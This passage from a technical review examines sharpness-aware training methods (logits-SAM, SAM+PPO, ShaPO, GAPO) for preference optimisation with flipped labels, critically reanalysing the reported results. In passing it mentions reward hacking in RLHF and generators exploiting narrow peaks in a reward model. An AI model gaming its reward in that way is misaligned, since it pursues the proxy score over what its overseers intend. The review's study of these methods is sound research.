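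Logits-SAM computes one perturbation from the DPO loss on the batch, whereas in the theory each response has its own. In image classifiers, using a single perturbation for a large batch brought little benefit.

Logits-SAM perturbs only the output layer and uses the full gradient at the new point. The gradient for the earlier layers passes through the perturbed output layer, so their part of the Jacobian changes too. Despite the similar name, logits-SAM therefore differs from logit-scale-only SAM, which keeps the original Jacobian.

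The two-layer linear network f = v·(Wx), with activations z = Wx, shows how much of the Jacobian effect could survive. If SAM perturbs only the last layer v, the two updates are

for v: σ(−m) × tz

for W: σ(−m) × [ tv − (ρ/‖z‖) z ] xᵀ

with the margin m also taken at the perturbed weights. The update for W still penalises large activations, but the update for v no longer penalises large last-layer weights. Logits-SAM might therefore keep part of the protection that Luo and colleagues' own theory leaves out, because with fixed features the Jacobian cannot change.

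### Results on three models

Luo and colleagues added logits-SAM to DPO and two related losses, SLiC-HF and CPO. SLiC-HF stops separating a pair once the gap in log-probability is large enough, and CPO drops DPO's reference model. They trained Pythia-2.8B on the HH dialogue data and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries, and they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and tested it on general instructions. Language models judged the answers. The table shows some of the win rates, as percentages, without and with logits-SAM. The HH and TL;DR win rates are measured against the data set's preferred responses. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are corrected for answer length.

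| Loss | HH | TL;DR | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.4 → 60.5 | 34.8 → 36.6 | 13.1 → 13.9 | 19.0 → 23.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 54.7 → 62.2 | 31.4 → 32.8 | 8.9 → 10.6 | 19.1 → 21.1 |
| CPO | 58.2 → 59.9 | 39.4 → 45.4 | 9.0 → 13.3 | 19.2 → 21.4 |

Logits-SAM did better in all 24 comparisons that Luo and colleagues report, including comparisons with the models before preference training and scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. But the 24 results come from only nine pairs of models, and none has an error bar. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone gives each score a standard error of nearly 2 points, which makes the overall pattern more convincing than any single gain.

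If logits-SAM worked only by reducing the squeezing effect, we would expect it to help DPO more than SLiC-HF or CPO. As Luo and colleagues implement them, SLiC-HF and CPO both include a term that directly raises the probability of preferred responses, which already counters the effect. But averaged over the four Pythia comparisons, logits-SAM added 4.5 points to SLiC-HF, 3.4 to CPO and 3.3 to DPO.

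The choice of radius also matters. These are the Pythia results for DPO, with the win rate against the model before preference training first and the win rate against the preferred response second:

| Radius ρ | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 70.5 / 56.4 | 84.2 / 34.8 |
| 0.00001 | 69.5 / 58.3 | 87.8 / 34.0 |
| 0.0001 | 72.3 / 60.5 | 89.6 / 36.6 |
| 0.001 | 68.5 / 59.5 | 84.3 / 29.9 |
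| 0.01 | 65.5 / 56.3 | 81.6 / 29.3 |

Only a radius of ρ = 0.0001 beat ordinary DPO on all four measures. Values ten times smaller or larger each did worse than ordinary DPO on two measures, and 0.01 did worse on all four. The headline results use the best of the several radii in this table, while ordinary DPO had only one attempt. Picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates the gain, so a fairer test would choose ρ on one set of prompts and report results on another.

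The Mistral training curves are less open to this criticism. With each of the three radii from 0.00001 to 0.001, logits-SAM had about the same training loss as ordinary DPO but a lower loss and higher accuracy on held-out preference pairs. This suggests logits-SAM generalises better, although the held-out labels may share any systematic bias in the training labels.

The safety experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. It followed the setup of Razin and colleagues, including their CHES filter, which removed half of the training pairs.

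| Model | Refusals, training requests | Refusals, test requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO with CHES filter | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| DPO with CHES filter and logits-SAM | 93.2% | 87.7% |

The test percentages are all consistent with a set of 65 requests. If so, DPO alone refused one request fewer than the original model, and adding logits-SAM increased refusals by three. DPO did little damage here for logits-SAM to repair, unlike in the Llama experiment, where the refusal rate fell by 41 points. The combination with the CHES filter is more impressive, with a gain of about 9 points on both sets, but the test gain is only six requests.

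### Did flatness cause the gains?

Luo and colleagues report only one comparison of sharpness, made at the end of Mistral-7B training. The trace of the parameter Hessian was 13,370 with ordinary training and 11,860 with logits-SAM, which is 11% lower. The trace of the logit Hessian was 5% lower with logits-SAM, at 258.6 compared with 273.2. They don't report how much these traces vary between runs.

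Even if the reduction is real, it doesn't show that flatness improved the answers. The trace can fall because the Jacobian shrinks or because the model becomes more confident, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Luo and colleagues also didn't flatten the model by another method to see whether it improved by the same amount. Their theory concerns how curvature affects each update during training, so it could be right even if the flatness of the final model made no difference.

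Random perturbations of the output layer would be a useful control for logits-SAM. In the LoRA experiments by Liu and colleagues, random noise did about as well as SAM on the adapters. If random perturbations also matched logits-SAM, the search for a steep direction would not explain the gain.

Luo and colleagues also never flipped any labels in their main experiments or appendices. The HH data probably contain many wrong labels already, so some of the gain on HH might come from greater resistance to them. Without a comparison at different flip rates, one can't separate this effect from a general improvement.

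### SAM in the reinforcement-learning stage

In RLHF, wrong labels affect the language model through the reward model, so developers could use SAM either when training the reward model or when training the language model with PPO.

Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, combined SAM with PPO to control simulated robots. Their SAM+PPO looks for parameters whose neighbours also earn a high return, the total reward over time. They call a maximum E-flat if the return stays exactly the same for every parameter change of length up to E. They call a policy Δ-action robust if the return stays the same when each action changes by up to Δ. Their main proposition says that an E-flat maximum is Δ*-action robust, with

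Δ* ≤ ‖J‖E + O(E²)

where J is the Jacobian of the policy's average action with respect to its parameters. The idea is that a parameter change ε changes the average action by about Jε. If the return survives the first change, it should also survive the second.

However, the inequality gives an upper bound on the robustness, and a guarantee needs a lower bound. Suppose J stretches parameter changes by a factor of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and E = 0.1. The flat region then covers action changes of up to 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. The formula gives 1, but the argument only supports a tolerance of 0.01 if the change can be in any direction.

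Lee and Yoon argue informally that a flat maximum should keep a high return if the reward function changes slightly. But a wrong reward during training changes the gradient, and flatness can make that kind of error worse. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts the proposition to imperfect rewards and allows a small drop in return. Its proof assumes that actions follow a Gaussian distribution, which does not hold for a language model choosing from a list of tokens.

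SAM improved PPO substantially in the robot experiments, where Lee and Yoon trained small networks on three tasks with five random seeds each. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the actions of trained HalfCheetah robots, PPO's return fell from 4,758 to 1,469, while SAM+PPO's fell from 6,523 to 4,949.

In the test closest to wrong labels, they added random noise to the rewards during training and then measured the return without noise:

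| Task | PPO, clean → noisy rewards | SAM+PPO, clean → noisy rewards | Largest Hessian eigenvalue, PPO → SAM+PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,820 → 3,688 | 6,530 → 5,990 | 15,193 → 276 |
| Hopper | 3,150 → 2,945 | 3,505 → 3,377 | 131 → 81 |
| Walker2d | 4,780 → 2,204 | 5,120 → 4,226 | 7,240 → 272 |

Noisy rewards reduced SAM+PPO's performance less than PPO's in every task, and SAM+PPO also found flatter maxima. The benefit was smallest on Hopper, where flatness changed least. This is consistent with the flatness explanation, but three tasks are only weak evidence. SAM+PPO also performed up to 35% better than PPO with clean rewards, so it improved training in general.

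The noise in this test averaged zero, so it tends to cancel out, unlike a systematic error that a reward model has learned from wrong labels. If the reward model overrates a certain style of answer, PPO will train the language model to produce that style, even if it finds a flat maximum of the reward.

### Sharpness in the reward model

Sharpness can also mean how much a reward model's score drops when its input, the answer being scored, changes slightly. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, a 2026 paper on image generators, Kim and Sim measured this while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its score from one reward model. Sharpness had correlations of −0.80 and −0.67 with the scores from two other reward models, which they used as stand-ins for human preferences. However, they took all the measurements over the course of training, so sharpness may have risen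 and quality fallen for separate reasons.

Their remedy leaves the reward model unchanged. It alters the generated image slightly to lower its reward, trains the generator on that lower score, and also perturbs the generator's weights as SAM does. Scores from the other reward models rose in every reported comparison, though sometimes by very little. The method may stop a generator from exploiting narrow peaks in the reward, but it can't correct a preference that the reward model learned from wrong labels and applies to all similar images.

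Training the reward model with SAM would be a more direct test. The evidence from classifiers should transfer better here than to DPO, because a reward model's loss has no reference model, and a margin of zero means the reward model is undecided between the two responses. In a two-layer linear reward model, the margin for a preference pair is v·W(x⁺ − x⁻), where x⁺ and x⁻ represent the two responses. This is the earlier network with x⁺ − x⁻ as its input, so perturbing the Jacobian would again penalise large last-layer weights, along with large differences between the two responses' activations. Luo and colleagues, Lee and Yoon, and Kim and Sim did not train a language reward model with SAM on wrong labels, so their experiments do not test this prediction.

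## Experiments with sharpness-based methods and flipped preference labels

ShaPO and GAPO, methods from two 2026 papers, use small perturbations of a language model's parameters to limit the damage from wrong preference labels. Both mostly beat DPO when some of the training labels were deliberately flipped. However, ShaPO's strongest version takes its training targets from a reward model trained on unflipped labels, and GAPO's advantage may come largely from giving all pairs similar weights.

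### ShaPO: SAM on one per cent of the neurons

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, start from the idea that a model's safety behaviour depends on a small share of its neurons. They argue that perturbing every parameter would also constrain neurons that have nothing to do with safety. ShaPO (sharpness-aware preference optimisation) therefore perturbs only the safety-related ones:

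1. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell safe responses from unsafe ones using the hidden states of the model's last layer. The probe's weights define a direction p in the space of hidden states.
2. Score the neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector v, scaled by its activity, to the hidden state. The score is |v·p|, and the 1% of neurons with the highest scores form the safety-related set.
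3. Take a SAM step that perturbs only the parameters of those neurons but updates the whole model. ShaPO does this at every fifth training step and trains normally at the others.

To support their selection of neurons, Yang and colleagues measured how much perturbing different neurons raised the loss. The probe selected fewer than 0.5% of the neurons, but these accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise, while random sets of the same size accounted for much less. The evidence that the probe isolates safety is weaker. When they translated the probe's direction into words, the list for Llama-3.2-3B was mostly insults and swear words, but the list for Qwen2.5-7B included code fragments such as "blackColor" and ".desktop".

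The token-level version of ShaPO applies this SAM step to DPO or a related loss. The reward-level version replaces the recorded label with a target computed from an outside reward model R:

t = σ( 10 × [ R(y⁺) − R(y⁻) ] )

loss = −[ t log q + (1 − t) log(1 − q) ]

Here q is the language model's probability that y⁺ beats y⁻. A reward gap of only 0.3 produces a target of 0.95, so the reward model in effect supplies a second set of nearly hard labels.

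### What the flip test measured

Yang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of safety comparisons, after flipping 10, 20 or 40% of the training labels. They kept the validation data clean and asked GPT-4.1-mini to compare the trained models' answers with the preferred responses in the data. They published the win rates only as a graph, which shows roughly 40% to 60% on Pythia and 65% to 90% on Llama. According to Yang and colleagues, the reward-level version had the highest win rate at every flip rate, and the token-level version also stayed ahead of DPO and its noise-tolerant variants.

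The reward-level result provides almost no evidence about sharpness, because flipping a label does not change the reward-level loss. A flip swaps y⁺ and y⁻, which turns t into 1 − t and q into 1 − q. This swaps the two terms of the loss, so their sum stays the same. With t = 0.95 and q = 0.7, for example, the loss is 0.40 before and after the flip. As published, the formula uses only the prompts and responses from the preference data, so flips should not affect any model trained with it, with or without SAM.

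The reward model was also trained on the correct labels, since it is a safety model that its developers trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF data without the artificial flips. Yang and colleagues themselves attribute the advantage at a 40% flip rate to a reward signal that is independent of the corrupted labels. Training on the same reward targets without the perturbation would test what sharpness adds.

The token-level version does learn from the flipped labels, so its results are more relevant. Some clean information may still enter through the probe, because it is trained on separate safe-or-unsafe labels for individual responses, and flipping a preference pair does not change those labels. But the probe is only used to choose which neurons to perturb, so this advantage is probably small.

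### Dr. DPO as the fair baseline

ShaPO's headline results look dramatic beside DPO. Yang and colleagues tested the models on four safety benchmarks that differ from the training data, and had two automatic judges count unsafe responses. These are the average percentages after training on the unflipped labels:

| Model | DPO | Dr. DPO | ShaPO, token-level | ShaPO, reward-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
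| Pythia-2.8B | 41.21 | 23.90 | 7.71 | 6.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.58 | 1.20 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.85 | 2.09 | 1.37 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.39 | 1.05 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Most of the improvement over DPO is already there with Dr. DPO, the loss that gives less weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model. On Llama-3-8B, Dr. DPO removes 20.8 of the 22.9 points and token-level ShaPO removes another 0.7. Pythia is the exception, with a further drop of 16 points that no other loss in the comparison came close to. (A model that refused every request would score 0% on this measure, so very low figures need not mean a better assistant.)

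The headline versions of ShaPO also appear to use the Dr. DPO loss themselves. A separate experiment combined SAM with plain DPO on Llama-3-8B and varied which neurons it perturbed. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses according to each judge:

| Neurons perturbed | Same data set, judge 1 | Same data set, judge 2 | Other benchmarks, judge 1 | Other benchmarks, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
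| None (plain DPO) | 26.57 | 14.41 | 28.78 | 16.91 |
| Random selection | 26.89 | 14.34 | 28.56 | 16.87 |
| All | 25.56 | 13.03 | 26.83 | 15.12 |
| Safety-related | 27.32 | 13.91 | 26.31 | 14.12 |

When the safety-related neurons are perturbed with plain DPO, an average of about 20% of responses on the other benchmarks are still unsafe. The headline figure of 1.37% for the same model must therefore come from a different loss, probably Dr. DPO. The reward-level scores in the main results also match an ablation that seems to build on Dr. DPO. The difference between ShaPO and DPO therefore includes whatever Dr. DPO contributes, as well as the effect of the sharpness step.

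The same table weakens the argument for choosing neurons selectively. Perturbing all the parameters beat plain DPO on all four measures and had the lowest rates on the original data set, although Yang and colleagues say that it suppresses features the model needs on unfamiliar data. Selective perturbation did better on the other benchmarks, but only by 0.5 and 1.0 points. Perturbing a random selection of neurons did not help, so it does matter which neurons SAM perturbs.

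Adding ShaPO to each of five losses raised win rates by 1.4 to 3.5% on Pythia-2.8B and by 1.5 to 2.2% on Llama-3.2-3B. The sharpness step therefore seems to improve existing losses, but by far less than the gap between DPO and the headline versions. Comparing Dr. DPO with and without the step, at each flip rate and over several runs, would show whether the improvement grows as more labels are flipped.

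### Flatter, but for which reason?

The theory behind ShaPO concerns changes to the parameters. Yang and colleagues call the distance that the parameters can move before the model becomes unsafe the "bypass boundary", and estimate it as

δ ≈ √( 2(τ − L) / λ )

where L is the current loss, τ is the loss at which behaviour counts as unsafe, and λ is the largest Hessian eigenvalue among the safety-related parameters. Cutting λ to a quarter would double the distance. But the formula covers a disturbance of fixed size, not the push of a wrong label, which can move the parameters further when λ is small.

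The curvature measurements also show that a model can become flatter without a sharpness term. Dr. DPO had a lower top eigenvalue than DPO, although its loss contains no perturbation. Larger margins may account for part of the flattening under ShaPO. Margins grew faster during training for the ShaPO versions than for any other method, and larger margins lower the curvature of a logistic loss while reducing its resistance to wrong labels. Yang and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of a smaller Jacobian, so the lower eigenvalues cannot explain why ShaPO held up better under flips.

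### GAPO: using a perturbation to weight the pairs

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim take a different approach, called geometric anchor preference optimisation (GAPO). GAPO perturbs the model to decide how much weight to give each pair, but computes the gradients for the update on the unperturbed model.

GAPO builds on SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. The margin in this method is

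M = log π(y⁺|x) / |y⁺| − log π(y⁻|x) / |y⁻|

and SimPO's loss is −log σ(βM − γ), where γ is a target for the margin. GAPO changes the loss as follows:

1. Average the margins of all the pairs in a small batch, and find the direction in parameter space that lowers this average fastest.
2. Move the parameters a distance ρ in that direction. The result is a temporary model, the anchor, which all the pairs in the batch share.
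3. Measure how far each pair's margin falls. This is the Anchor Gap, Γ = M(model) − M(anchor).
4. Restore the parameters and minimise −log σ(βΓ − γ), treating the anchor's margin as a constant.

Since the anchor's margin is a constant, each pair still pushes the parameters along ∇M, exactly as in SimPO. Only the weight changes, from βσ(γ − βM) to βσ(γ − βΓ). The table shows three invented pairs with β = 2.5 and γ = 0.1, leaving out the common factor β:

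| Margin, current model | Margin, anchor | SimPO weight | GAPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| −0.60 | −0.70 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

SimPO gives the pair in the middle row almost three times the weight of the others because the model ranks its two responses in the opposite order from the label. GAPO gives it the same weight as the pair in the top row because the perturbation lowers both margins by 0.10. GAPO reduces the weight of the pair in the bottom row because its margin drops sharply under the perturbation. Cho and colleagues call such pairs brittle and expect wrong labels to be common among them.

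GAPO is therefore a reweighting method. Like logit-scale-only SAM, which contributed little in ResNet-18, it changes the weight on each example and keeps the original Jacobian. But its weights depend on how much the margin changes rather than on the margin itself.

### Random flips and length-based flips

The main noise test used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's HH data. Besides random flips, Cho and colleagues flipped pairs according to the lengths of the responses, so that the training labels increasingly favoured the shorter one. This makes it one of the few tests with a systematic error. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ordered as labelled:

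| Flip rate | Random: DPO | Random: Dr. DPO | Random: GAPO | Length-based: DPO | Length-based: Dr. DPO | Length-based: GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

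Under random flips, GAPO was the most accurate at every rate because it started higher, but it was not less sensitive to the flips. Between 0 and 40%, GAPO lost 7.0 points, Dr. DPO 7.4 and DPO 6.3. GAPO's lead over Dr. DPO never exceeds 1 point, and DPO's accuracy sometimes rises with more flips, which suggests that single runs vary by at least that much. The Dr. DPO figures at 0 and 40% are identical to those Wu and colleagues published in 2024, so they may come from that paper and not from a new run in the same set-up.

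The length-based flips separate the methods more clearly. Dr. DPO did worse than DPO from a 20% flip rate onwards and ended up ordering fewer than 50% of the test pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. These flips can strongly bias the labels towards shorter responses. If half of the original labels favour the longer response and only those are flipped, a 40% flip rate leaves just 10% of all labels favouring the longer response. A model then learns early on that shorter is better, and Dr. DPO greatly reduces the influence of correct labels that strongly contradict this rule.

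GAPO kept its lead over Dr. DPO, which was 9.1 points at a 20% flip rate. It still lost 14.8 points in total, and it only tied with DPO at a 40% flip rate. All three methods failed under a length bias at that level.

Part of GAPO's lead here may come from averaging the log-probabilities of the words in a response, as SimPO does. DPO and Dr. DPO add them up, so length directly affects the size of the margin. Cho and colleagues did not include SimPO in the Pythia tests, so one can't tell whether the Anchor Gap or the averaging protected the model from the length bias.

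They did include SimPO in a smaller test on Mistral-7B, with 20% random flips in UltraFeedback. The scores are AlpacaEval 2 win rates:

| Method | No added flips, corrected for length | 20% flips, corrected for length | 20% flips, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 32.1 | 25.1 | 24.6 |
| Dr. DPO | – | 27.4 | 23.3 |
| GAPO | 35.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 |

GAPO again scored higher than SimPO, but the flipped labels lowered its score by 7.9 points and SimPO's by 7.0. Both methods kept 78% of their original score. GAPO's uncorrected win rate fell less, by 8.8 points from 38.7%, compared with 10.2 points from 34.8% for SimPO. However, that measure tends to favor longer answers, so it is the weaker evidence.

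The lead of 0.4 points over Dr. DPO is too small to interpret. In three repeat runs without flipped labels, GAPO averaged 34.5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and SimPO averaged 31.4 with a standard deviation of 1.4. These repeats are good evidence that GAPO improves on SimPO with ordinary labels. Cho and colleagues did not repeat the runs with flipped labels.

### How well the Anchor Gap finds flipped labels

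To check whether GAPO reduces the influence of wrong labels, Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random and followed 2,000 pairs through the first pass over the data. The flipped pairs gradually lost weight relative to the others, and by the end their average weight was 16.9% lower.

They also ranked the pairs by weight. Flipped labels made up 30.1% of the fifth with the lowest weights and 16.9% of the fifth with the highest. If the sample contained 20% flips overall, the remaining three-fifths contained about 17.7%. The Anchor Gap therefore gives the lowest weights to a group with somewhat more errors, but it barely distinguishes among the other pairs. About 70% of the pairs in the lowest group had correct labels, and Cho and colleagues warn against using the weight to detect errors.

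A 16.9% reduction makes little difference to the total. With equal weights for all pairs, flipped labels would have 20% of the total weight, and with GAPO's average weights they have

(0.2 × 0.831) / (0.2 × 0.831 + 0.8) = 17.2%

By this measure, GAPO has the same effect as lowering the flip rate from 20% to 17.2%. Under DPO, wrong labels had 29% of the total weight when the margins were ±0.5 and 65% when they were ±2. Most of GAPO's reduction therefore comes from using weights that don't depend on the size of the margin, rather than from the Anchor Gap. These figures don't account for the length of each pair's gradient. A pair with a long gradient tends to have a large gap, so GAPO may give it less weight while it still has a large effect on the update.

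A different experiment also points to gradient length. Cho and colleagues computed the Anchor Gap once, before preference training, then trained ordinary SimPO models on the pairs with the smallest gaps, the pairs with the largest gaps, or a random selection. With 30% of the data, the small-gap pairs gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 13.8, the random pairs 12.8 and the large-gap pairs 9.8. Training on small-gap pairs also produced smaller gradients and changed the model less.

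But the ranking was less clear on held-out preference pairs. With 70% of the data, accuracy was 74.7% for small gaps, 72.4% for random pairs and 72.6% for large gaps. The large-gap pairs matched or slightly beat the random ones at all three data sizes, which would be odd if large gaps mainly marked bad labels.

### Why flipped pairs do not gain weight

Puzzlingly, one would expect GAPO to give extra weight to wrongly labelled pairs. Its perturbation lowers the average margin, and most labels in the batch are correct, so it should weaken whatever pattern the correct labels share. That should raise the margin of a wrongly labelled pair and make its Anchor Gap negative, and GAPO gives extra weight to pairs with a negative gap.

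For example, suppose every pair depends on the same pattern, and the perturbation lowers the margins of correct pairs by 0.1 and raises those of flipped pairs by 0.1. With β = 2.5 and γ = 0.1, the weights are 0.46 for correct pairs and 0.59 for flipped pairs. At a 20% flip rate, flipped pairs would then get 24% of the total weight instead of 20%, so GAPO would be worse than equal weights.

In practice, almost no pairs oppose the batch. Cho and colleagues split the Anchor Gap into

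Γ ≈ ρ‖∇M‖α − ½ρ²κ

where α is the cosine similarity between the pair's gradient and the batch average, and κ is the curvature of the pair's margin in the direction of the perturbation. They measured α for 1,984 pairs in 31 batches on a GAPO-trained Mistral-7B. It was positive for 99.4% of the pairs, with a median of 0.084.

However, the batch average includes the gradient of the pair being compared with it, and this alone makes α positive. If the 64 gradients in a batch were equally long and mutually orthogonal, each would still have a cosine of 1/√64 = 0.125 with their average. The real gradients vary widely in length, and with the reported spread, orthogonal gradients would have a median α of about 0.07, close to the measured 0.084. The measurement is therefore what we would expect if the gradients of different pairs hardly overlap and each pair mostly responds to its own contribution to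 the average.

The same reasoning gives a condition for when flipped pairs start to gain weight. Let c be the typical cosine between the gradients of two correctly labelled pairs, and assume all gradients have equal length. A flipped pair opposes the average of a batch of n pairs, at a flip rate of ε, when

c > 1 / ( (n − 1)(1 − 2ε) )

At a 20% flip rate, the threshold is 0.026 for a batch of 64. But GAPO's preferred training setting builds each anchor from only eight pairs, which raises the threshold to 0.24. Small anchor batches keep a flipped pair's own contribution large enough to protect GAPO from the problem. In tests without added flips, anchors built from 1, 4, 8 and 16 pairs gave win rates of 35.7, 37.2, 38.7 and 36.5%. Repeating these tests with flips would test the explanation, because larger anchor batches should then do more harm. One could also leave each pair out of the average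 that determines its own anchor.

This explains the absence of extra weight but not the 16.9% reduction. Flipping a label reverses ∇M without changing its length, and a pair's own contribution to α is positive either way. The curvature term may cause the reduction, because κ changes sign when the label is flipped. Gradient lengths might also come to differ between flipped and correct pairs as the model memorises some of the errors. Cho and colleagues did not measure α, κ or gradient length separately for the two groups, so the cause remains unknown.

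Noise-aware versions of SAM for classifiers deal with contaminated perturbations more directly. According to *NCSAM*, Clean-aware SAM builds the perturbation mainly from examples it estimates to be correctly labelled, while NCSAM keeps all the examples and corrects the perturbation itself. ShaPO and GAPO neither favour examples that seem correctly labelled nor correct the perturbation.

### Would equal weights do as well?

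Much of GAPO's robustness may come from its underlying linear loss rather than from the Anchor Gap. If ρ = 0, the anchor is the current model, so every gap is zero and every pair has the same weight, βσ(γ). GAPO then becomes training with a linear loss, which tolerates random flips without any perturbation. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies symmetric losses, the wider family that includes the linear loss, for preference data. It covers cases where errors in the two directions have different rates, each below one half.

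Cho and colleagues do not report a run with equal weights, with or without flips. The smallest radius they tried was 0.025. These are the uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates without added flips:

| Model | SimPO, no perturbation | GAPO, ρ = 0.025 | GAPO, ρ = 0.05 | GAPO, ρ = 0.075 | GAPO, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 37.9 | 38.7 | 37.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 20.3 | 20.8 | 23.7 | 20.5 | 20.2 |

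On Mistral, halving the chosen radius of 0.05 roughly halves every gap but keeps 3.1 of the 3.9 points gained over SimPO, as one would expect if most of the gain came from the similar weights. On Llama, nearly the whole gain disappears at every radius except the chosen one. The Llama results fit neither that explanation nor a dependable benefit from the Anchor Gap, and look more like the best of several noisy runs.

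One control offers some evidence against the simpler explanation that GAPO does better only because its weight ignores the size of the margin. Cho and colleagues replaced the gap in GAPO's weight with the normalised length of each pair's gradient, so the weight still ignored the margin. On Mistral, this version's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score was 33.5, above SimPO's 32.1 but below GAPO's 35.7.

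But the two methods rank the pairs similarly. In the measurements on Mistral, first-order estimates of the Anchor Gap and gradient length had a rank correlation of 0.91, and their top fifths overlapped by 86%. With rankings this close, the difference in scores may depend on how far apart the weights are, which the normalisation affects. The control also used ordinary labels, so it provides little evidence about flipped ones. Repeating the flip tests with ρ set to zero would settle the question without adding computation to each training step.

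### GAPO against ordinary SAM

If perturbations of the parameters help for reasons unrelated to the Anchor Gap, ordinary SAM should provide some of the same benefit. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with SimPO and SAM, using GAPO's radius of 0.05, again without flipping labels:

| Benchmark | SimPO | SimPO with SAM | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 32.1 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.0 | 20.1 | 22.7 |
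| GSM8K (maths) | 36.6 | 38.6 | 40.3 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 66.3 | 66.1 | 66.3 |

SAM achieved more than three-quarters of GAPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and about half of its gain on GSM8K, but slightly lowered the Arena-Hard score. SAM was tested only at the radius that suited GAPO, so better tuning might close more of the gap. These results support the claim that SAM can improve preference training, but they do not show that it protects against wrong labels. Luo and colleagues' experiments with logits-SAM do not show this either, because both sets of experiments used the datasets' labels unchanged.

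When Cho and colleagues had GAPO perturb only the output layer of the Llama-3-8B base model, the win rate was 20.7%, barely above SimPO's 20.3% and 3 percentage points below full-model GAPO. This isn't necessarily evidence against logits-SAM, which perturbs the same layer, because there the perturbation affects the gradients of all the earlier layers, whereas GAPO uses it only to set one weight per pair. Also, the full-model run used the radius that had worked best for it, and perturbing fewer parameters may require a different one.

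Curvature explains little of the difference between these methods. Cho and colleagues estimated the largest Hessian eigenvalue for the output layer alone and found 149.6 for DPO, 158.8 for SimPO and 145.1 for GAPO. GAPO is 9% flatter than SimPO on this measure. But SimPO is sharper than DPO and scores 5 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, so flatter models did not consistently give better answers, even among these three. The most negative eigenvalue varied more: −143.1 for DPO, −106.9 for SimPO and −81.4 for GAPO. Cho and colleagues treat the measurement as supporting evidence, not as the main explanation.

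### What the methods cost

The table compares training times with the ordinary loss that each method starts from:

| Method | Training time relative to the ordinary loss |
|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | about the same |
| Logits-SAM | 1.02–1.03 times |
| ShaPO, token-level | 1.3–1.9 times |
| ShaPO, reward-level | 1.9–2.2 times |
| GAPO | about 2 times |

ShaPO makes one extra pass at every fifth step, which should add about 20% to training time, but training Llama-3-8B took 89 minutes with the token-level version and 46 with DPO. The published algorithm computes the perturbation at every step and discards it four times out of five, which may explain the difference. If so, a simple change to the code would remove most of the extra time.

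Yang and colleagues gave every method the same number of passes through the data, so ShaPO used more compute than the other methods. Cho and colleagues also compared GAPO with SimPO at equal training time. On Mistral-7B, three hours allowed one pass with GAPO, which scored 35.7, or two passes with SimPO, which scored 33.0. In an hour and a half, half a pass with GAPO scored 31.5 and a full pass with SimPO scored 32.1. GAPO therefore beat SimPO only with the longer training time, and only on labels with no added errors. With flipped labels, a second pass could lead the SimPO-trained model to memorise more of the errors, so the comparison would also need a SimPO run that stops after one pass.
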